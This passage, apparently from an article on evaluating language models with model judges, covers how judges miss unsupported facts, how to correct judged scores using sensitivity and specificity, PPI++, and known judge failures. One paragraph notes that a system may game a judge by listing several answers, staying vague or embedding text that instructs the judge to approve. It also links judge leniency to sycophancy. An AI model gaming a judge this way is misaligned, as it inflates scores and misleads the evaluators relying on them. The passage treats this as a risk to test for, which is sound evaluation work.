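The instructions were not obviously at fault. The first question asked about unsupported facts, and the prompt gave the example of a text that called a novel "published in English" when the input gave only its country. The judges still missed this kind of error almost every time. They may have accepted additions they believed to be true, but nobody has tested this.

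Human labels support the judges' results on omissions. People found that T5-large had left out at least one fact in 11 of the 110 outputs and Nemotron in only 1. DeepSeek found 10 of T5-large's 11 and GLM found 9, and both found Nemotron's. T5-large's higher BLEU score therefore doesn't show that it conveys the facts better than Nemotron. It leaves out more of them, and its advantage in faithfulness, if any, is too small to detect in 110 outputs. Nobody labelled GPT-5 mini's outputs, so the only evidence for that model comes from the judges.

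The human labels may be biased towards the judges, because the second researcher could read the judges' explanations before deciding. The counts also exclude errors that everyone missed. Priyanka and colleagues therefore treat the judges' detection rates as upper bounds.

Prompt wording affected this study too. In early tests, GPT-5 mini was told only to generate text from a graph. It mistook the markers that separate the parts of a fact for names and wrote about "Entity H". A longer prompt that explained the markers stopped this. A judge should still mark such an output wrong, but the model made the error because the prompt didn't explain the markers, not because it couldn't write the sentence.

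### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can correct the overall score. This requires two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. If q is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts and p is the share that are really correct, then

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

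If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 accepts 70% of a system's outputs, the system's estimated accuracy is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67. Counting gives the same result. If 200 of 300 outputs are correct, the judge accepts 190 of those and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, for a total of 210, or 70%.

This judge distorts low scores much more. If a system is really right 20% of the time, the judge correctly accepts 19% of its outputs and wrongly accepts another 16%, for a total of 35%. If exact match had given the true 20%, the 15-point rise would come entirely from the judge's errors, but an evaluator might conclude that format had hidden 15 points of ability. The judge's score is too low only when true accuracy is above 80%.

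The two rates come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty of that sample in the interval. With n judged outputs, m₁ labelled outputs that are correct and m₀ that are wrong, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² · sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

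The first term inside the brackets is the ordinary sampling error of the judged score. The other terms reflect uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. The divisor makes all of these terms larger when the judge is poor. For the 95% interval, Lee and colleagues take the square root, multiply by 1.96 and make small adjustments for limited samples.

If the 70% score comes from 1,000 judged outputs, and the judge's error rates are estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong labelled outputs, the corrected interval runs from about 60% to 74%. The uncorrected interval, 67% to 73%, is less than half as wide and centred on the wrong value. About two-thirds of the corrected interval's variance comes from the labelled calibration set, so labelling more outputs would narrow the interval much more than judging more.

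In simulations with a somewhat worse judge, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy close to the intended 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did except at a few values. The corrected intervals can be wide. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

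### Why each system needs its own error rates

A judge's specificity depends on which mistakes a system makes. Suppose the judge in the example also accepts 70% of a second system's outputs, but rejects only half of its errors because they are harder to spot. The second system's corrected score is then (0.70 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1), or 44%, which is more than 20 points below the first system's, even though the judge scored them the same.

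In the text-generation study, GLM rejected 11 of T5-large's 14 unfaithful outputs but none of Nemotron's 9. If an evaluator used GLM's error rates on T5-large to correct Nemotron's results on the full test set, Nemotron's share of faithful outputs would be 99.5%, compared with about 92% according to the human labels. With DeepSeek as the judge, the same procedure gives 103%, which is impossible. Using the judges' error rates on Nemotron itself doesn't work either, because each judge accepts Nemotron's faithful and unfaithful outputs at nearly the same rate, which makes the divisor in the correction close to zero for DeepSeek and slightly below zero for GLM.

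Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the less accurate model appear better. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. After this correction, Gemma appeared to be 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with another, and both intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected scores also favored Qwen, but by 12.7 and 11.5 points, so the correction made the comparison worse.

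Both judges had trouble recognising Gemma's wrong answers. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The judges scored 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the intervals then ran from about −64 points to +35 or more, too wide to be useful.

The shared correction can also mislead when a check finds no clear difference in error rates. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, and their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still produced confident estimates of the gap, at 8.9 and 5.7 points.

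Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled accuracy of a sample of the system's own outputs. It adjusts this figure by a fraction of the difference between the judge's acceptance rate on all outputs and its rate on the sample. When the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels. In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but estimated its size at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

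Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ and related methods become biased if the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the test set, which would happen if an evaluator deliberately picked difficult outputs. The simpler formula still works in that case, provided that the judge's error rates on correct and on wrong outputs are the same in both sets. For a single low score, the safest design is to label a random sample of that system's own outputs, which suits either method.

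Readers can check a judged score only if the report states whether and how it was corrected, how many labelled outputs came from each system, and what the judge's sensitivity and specificity were, with uncertainty intervals. When two systems answer the same questions, the interval for the difference between their scores should be calculated from the paired answers.

### How many labels a judge saves

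Since calibration requires human labels, an evaluator could skip the judge and estimate accuracy directly from those labels. Lee and colleagues compared the two options for the same number of labels. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that the corrected judge can do better only when both exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, it does better if the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. A judge is therefore least useful when the true accuracy is very low or very high.

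For the judge with rates of 0.95 and 0.80 and a true accuracy of two-thirds, 100 calibration labels give about the same precision as 147 labels used directly. With PPI++, those 100 labels match about 247. Both figures assume an unlimited supply of judged outputs, so the saving on a real benchmark would be smaller.

Real judges are often not good enough to improve on direct labelling. Lee and colleagues tested seven on preferences between chatbots, and none beat direct labelling, though the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1 mini beat direct labelling on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a score of 20% is roughly right may do best to label 100 random outputs without using a judge.

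### Known failures of model judges

Some judges cannot recognise a wrong answer because they cannot answer the question themselves. This is the most likely reason DeepSeek V3's agreement fell from 0.98 to 0.72 when it judged without the reference. The risk is greatest on the hardest benchmarks, where scores are lowest and evaluators most want a second opinion. Giving the judge a reference answer mostly solves this, but only if the reference is correct. On a database benchmark with faulty reference queries, a judge that relies on them will repeat their errors.

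Judges without the reference also tend to be lenient. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 80% of the errors DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini made as judges came from accepting wrong answers. They suggest a link to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. Both models are old, and newer ones probably judge better. But some are still lenient, since the judges that missed nearly all the unsupported additions were released in 2026.

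A system may also learn to get undeserved credit from the judge by listing several answers, staying vague, or including text that instructs the judge to approve. Chandak and colleagues mention the risk of vague and multiple answers but did not test it. They expect this pressure wherever developers optimise for a judged score, and they suggest also publishing a multiple-choice score, which would help reveal a system that does well only under the judge. An evaluator can also give the judge bad answers, such as an empty one, a list of five candidates and a confident wrong one, and count how many it accepts.

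Finally, judges are often inconsistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked models to compare pairs of answers and then swapped the order. When the answers were similar in quality, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their preference in nearly a quarter of cases. People were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. Having the model write explicit criteria before judging reduced the inconsistency by 16%.

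In these comparisons the judge picks the better answer, and its verdicts should be steadier on questions with a definite answer. Running the judge twice is still a simple precaution, and a person can review any output whose verdict changes. Agreement between two different judges is less reassuring than it seems, since DeepSeek and GLM both passed almost all of the unsupported additions.

### What a perfect judge cannot settle

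Even a judge that made no mistakes could establish only how many outputs were correct, not whether the system worked them out or remembered them. WebNLG17 has been public since 2017, and a later benchmark, DART, includes its data, so a model may have seen the test facts along with sentences that describe them. Detecting this would require changed questions, such as ones with invented names or newer facts.

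Even if a judge makes no mistakes, its verdicts on one set of questions don't show how a system would do on others. On WebNLG17, with DeepSeek as the judge, T5-large was unfaithful in 8% of its outputs for inputs of one or two facts and in 26% for inputs of four or more. The average of 17.5% depends on how many long inputs the benchmark includes, and it would be a poor guide to a report based on fifty facts, since WebNLG17's inputs contain at most seven. Systems still need to be tested on new structures and sources, and a good judge makes those tests easier to interpret because unfamiliar conventions no longer lower the score.

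An output that a person can use may be useless to a program, as with an extra column in a database result. Software that reads the line after "Final answer:" would get nothing from the mathematics outputs in which the scorer could not find Llama 3 70B's answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues point out that following a format is useful in itself but should not be mixed into a measure of mathematics. For a system that will feed other software, an evaluator can report the share of outputs that are correct and the share that are both correct and readable by that software.
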